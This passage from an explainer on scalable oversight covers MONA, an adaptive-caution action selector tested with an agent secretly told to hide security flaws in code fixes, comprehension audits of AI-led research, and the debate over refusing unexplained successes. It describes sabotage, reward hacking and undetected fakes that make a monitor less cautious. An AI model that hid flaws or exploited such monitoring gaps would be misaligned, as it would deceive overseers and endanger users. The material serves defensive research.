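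The overseer can recover some of the lost performance by letting the agent learn from outcomes over a longer period before approval takes over. In the camera task, lengthening the period made success more reliable but eventually brought the cheating back. Lindner advises using the longest period in which the agent can't cause a catastrophe or begin a plan that nobody could recover from. An owner with an irreplaceable diamond would have to choose a very short period.

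In 2025, MONA's developers considered the method unnecessary for the systems of the time and advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures is unacceptable and the overseer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

### Adjusting caution after each failure

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave training alone and control which actions an agent carries out. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is, U. A panel of weaker overseers scores every action, including a safe fallback such as doing nothing. For each action, the penalty Δ adds up how far each overseer's score is from the score that overseer gave the fallback. The system picks the action with the highest value of

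U − λΔ,

where λ sets the level of caution. Afterwards it observes the loss ℓ, from 0 for no harm to 1, and changes λ by

η(ℓ − α).

Here α is the average loss that people will tolerate, and η is the size of the adjustments. The system becomes more cautious after a harmful action and slightly less cautious after a harmless one.

Suppose λ starts at λ₀, and the system always chooses the fallback once λ reaches some level L. Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions the average loss is at most

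α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1) / n.

Losses above the target raise λ. Once λ exceeds L, the system takes only the fallback, which causes no loss, so λ falls again. With a target of 5 per cent, L = 2, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the limit on average loss is 26 per cent after 100 actions and 7.1 per cent after 1,000. This limit holds even if an opponent chooses the situations.

To test the method, Overman and Bayati had an AI agent write three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, they secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. They scored each fix with ten calls to a weaker model and used the quickest attempt as the fallback.

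| Which fix the system used | Problems where it used a flawed fix | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| **Always the most thorough** | 55.0% | 29.0% |
| **Chosen with a 20% target** | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| **Chosen with a 5% target** | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| **Always the quickest** | 0.0% | 12.0% |

The method met its targets, but with the 5 per cent target, caution left the system with only 2.3 of the 17 percentage points that separate the quickest fixes from the most thorough. In a text-based game with moral choices, by contrast, a 15 per cent target cut ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no clear loss of reward.

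The guarantee requires a fallback that never causes a loss, and overseers whose scores distinguish every other action from it. Somebody must also observe the losses, though the method tolerates some noise and delay. An undetected fake violates this last condition. If the burglar takes the diamond and the camera still shows one, the system records no loss and lowers λ, so it becomes less cautious after each undetected theft. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes, because it controls an average. It works best for mistakes that people can discover soon and repair.

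### Testing whether people still understand the work

AI companies face a version of the owner's decision when AI models do their research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and approves the result, without having to understand it.

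*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes making understanding a condition for continuing. Auditors from outside the team pick a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice, who must explain the design, the code's behaviour and the decisions behind it without AI help. They can share the questions, but someone must understand each important part. They don't have to explain why a trained network behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry fully can. An unexplained result can therefore still pass if people understand the experiment that produced it.

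If a team can't show that it understands why an AI's action succeeded, the team pauses the work and the company pauses any release that depends on it until the team can show this. After repeated failures, the team loses its authority to release anything, and the company withdraws releases that relied on the team's work.

The auditors would examine only a sample. If people don't understand a quarter of the research, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5 per cent, the same number of audits has only about a 58 per cent chance, and reaching 99 per cent would take 90 audits. The audits are therefore better at detecting a general loss of understanding than at finding one bad result.

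The proposal includes some evidence that people are paying less attention. In a study of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, the median amount of code from regular contributors rose by 183 per cent between early 2024 and mid-2026. Human reviewers' comments per line fell to 36 per cent of the earlier rate on changes that showed signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent on other changes. The drop in comments may partly reflect better code, and company projects may differ from open-source ones.

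Nobody has tried the audits at a leading AI company, and the grading standards need testing. Auditors may also hesitate to fail a company that pays them or controls their access. Even a fair audit would show only that people understand the work, not that the research is correct.

### Whether to refuse what nobody understands

One argument against refusing is that it gives up benefits. An owner who refuses every plan they can't understand will lose some diamonds that the SmartVault would have saved, and a company that refuses unexplained research may miss treatments or safety methods that work. Another is that refusing makes little sense when a good check is available, as with a machine-checked proof.

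Competitors may not refuse either, as Christiano and colleagues feared. The decision rule shows how this changes an overseer's choice. Suppose refusing now costs 5, because a rival takes the business. A real success still brings 1 and a false one still costs 20, so acting is better than refusing when

1 − 21p > −5.

The highest acceptable chance that the plan is false rises from 4.8 per cent to about 29 per cent, and the hard task needs three checks instead of four. But the rival's behaviour hasn't made the plan safer. If ten companies each act on one plan with an independent 9 per cent chance of being false, there is a 61 per cent chance that at least one plan is false. If a single failure would harm everyone, each company's sensible response to competition leaves them all worse off.

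The main argument for refusing to accept an unexplained success is that it may hide an error nobody sees. If a company accepts 100 results, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of being false, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one is false, and later work may build on it. According to the proposal for comprehension audits, a flaw in AI research can end up in a trained model, where people may never detect it and can remove it only by retraining the model. People who have stopped following the work are also less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

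Some developers hope that AI reviewers can replace human understanding. The start-up Recursive, for example, embraces self-improving AI research and uses automated reviews to look for reward hacking. It acknowledges that making this safe is an open research problem. The proposal for audits, by contrast, would keep people in control until somebody makes a strong case that they can safely step back.

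Refusal is easiest to justify when the fallback is good and the possible loss is permanent, and hardest when people can find and fix mistakes quickly, because they then learn from each failure. The argument about competitors is strong against one company refusing alone but much weaker against a rule that binds all companies, because a common rule removes most of the competitive disadvantage of refusing. The same conclusion appears in the proposal for audits, whose weakest point is that competition will probably tempt companies to relax them. The proposal describes external mandates on all companies as the strongest remedy.
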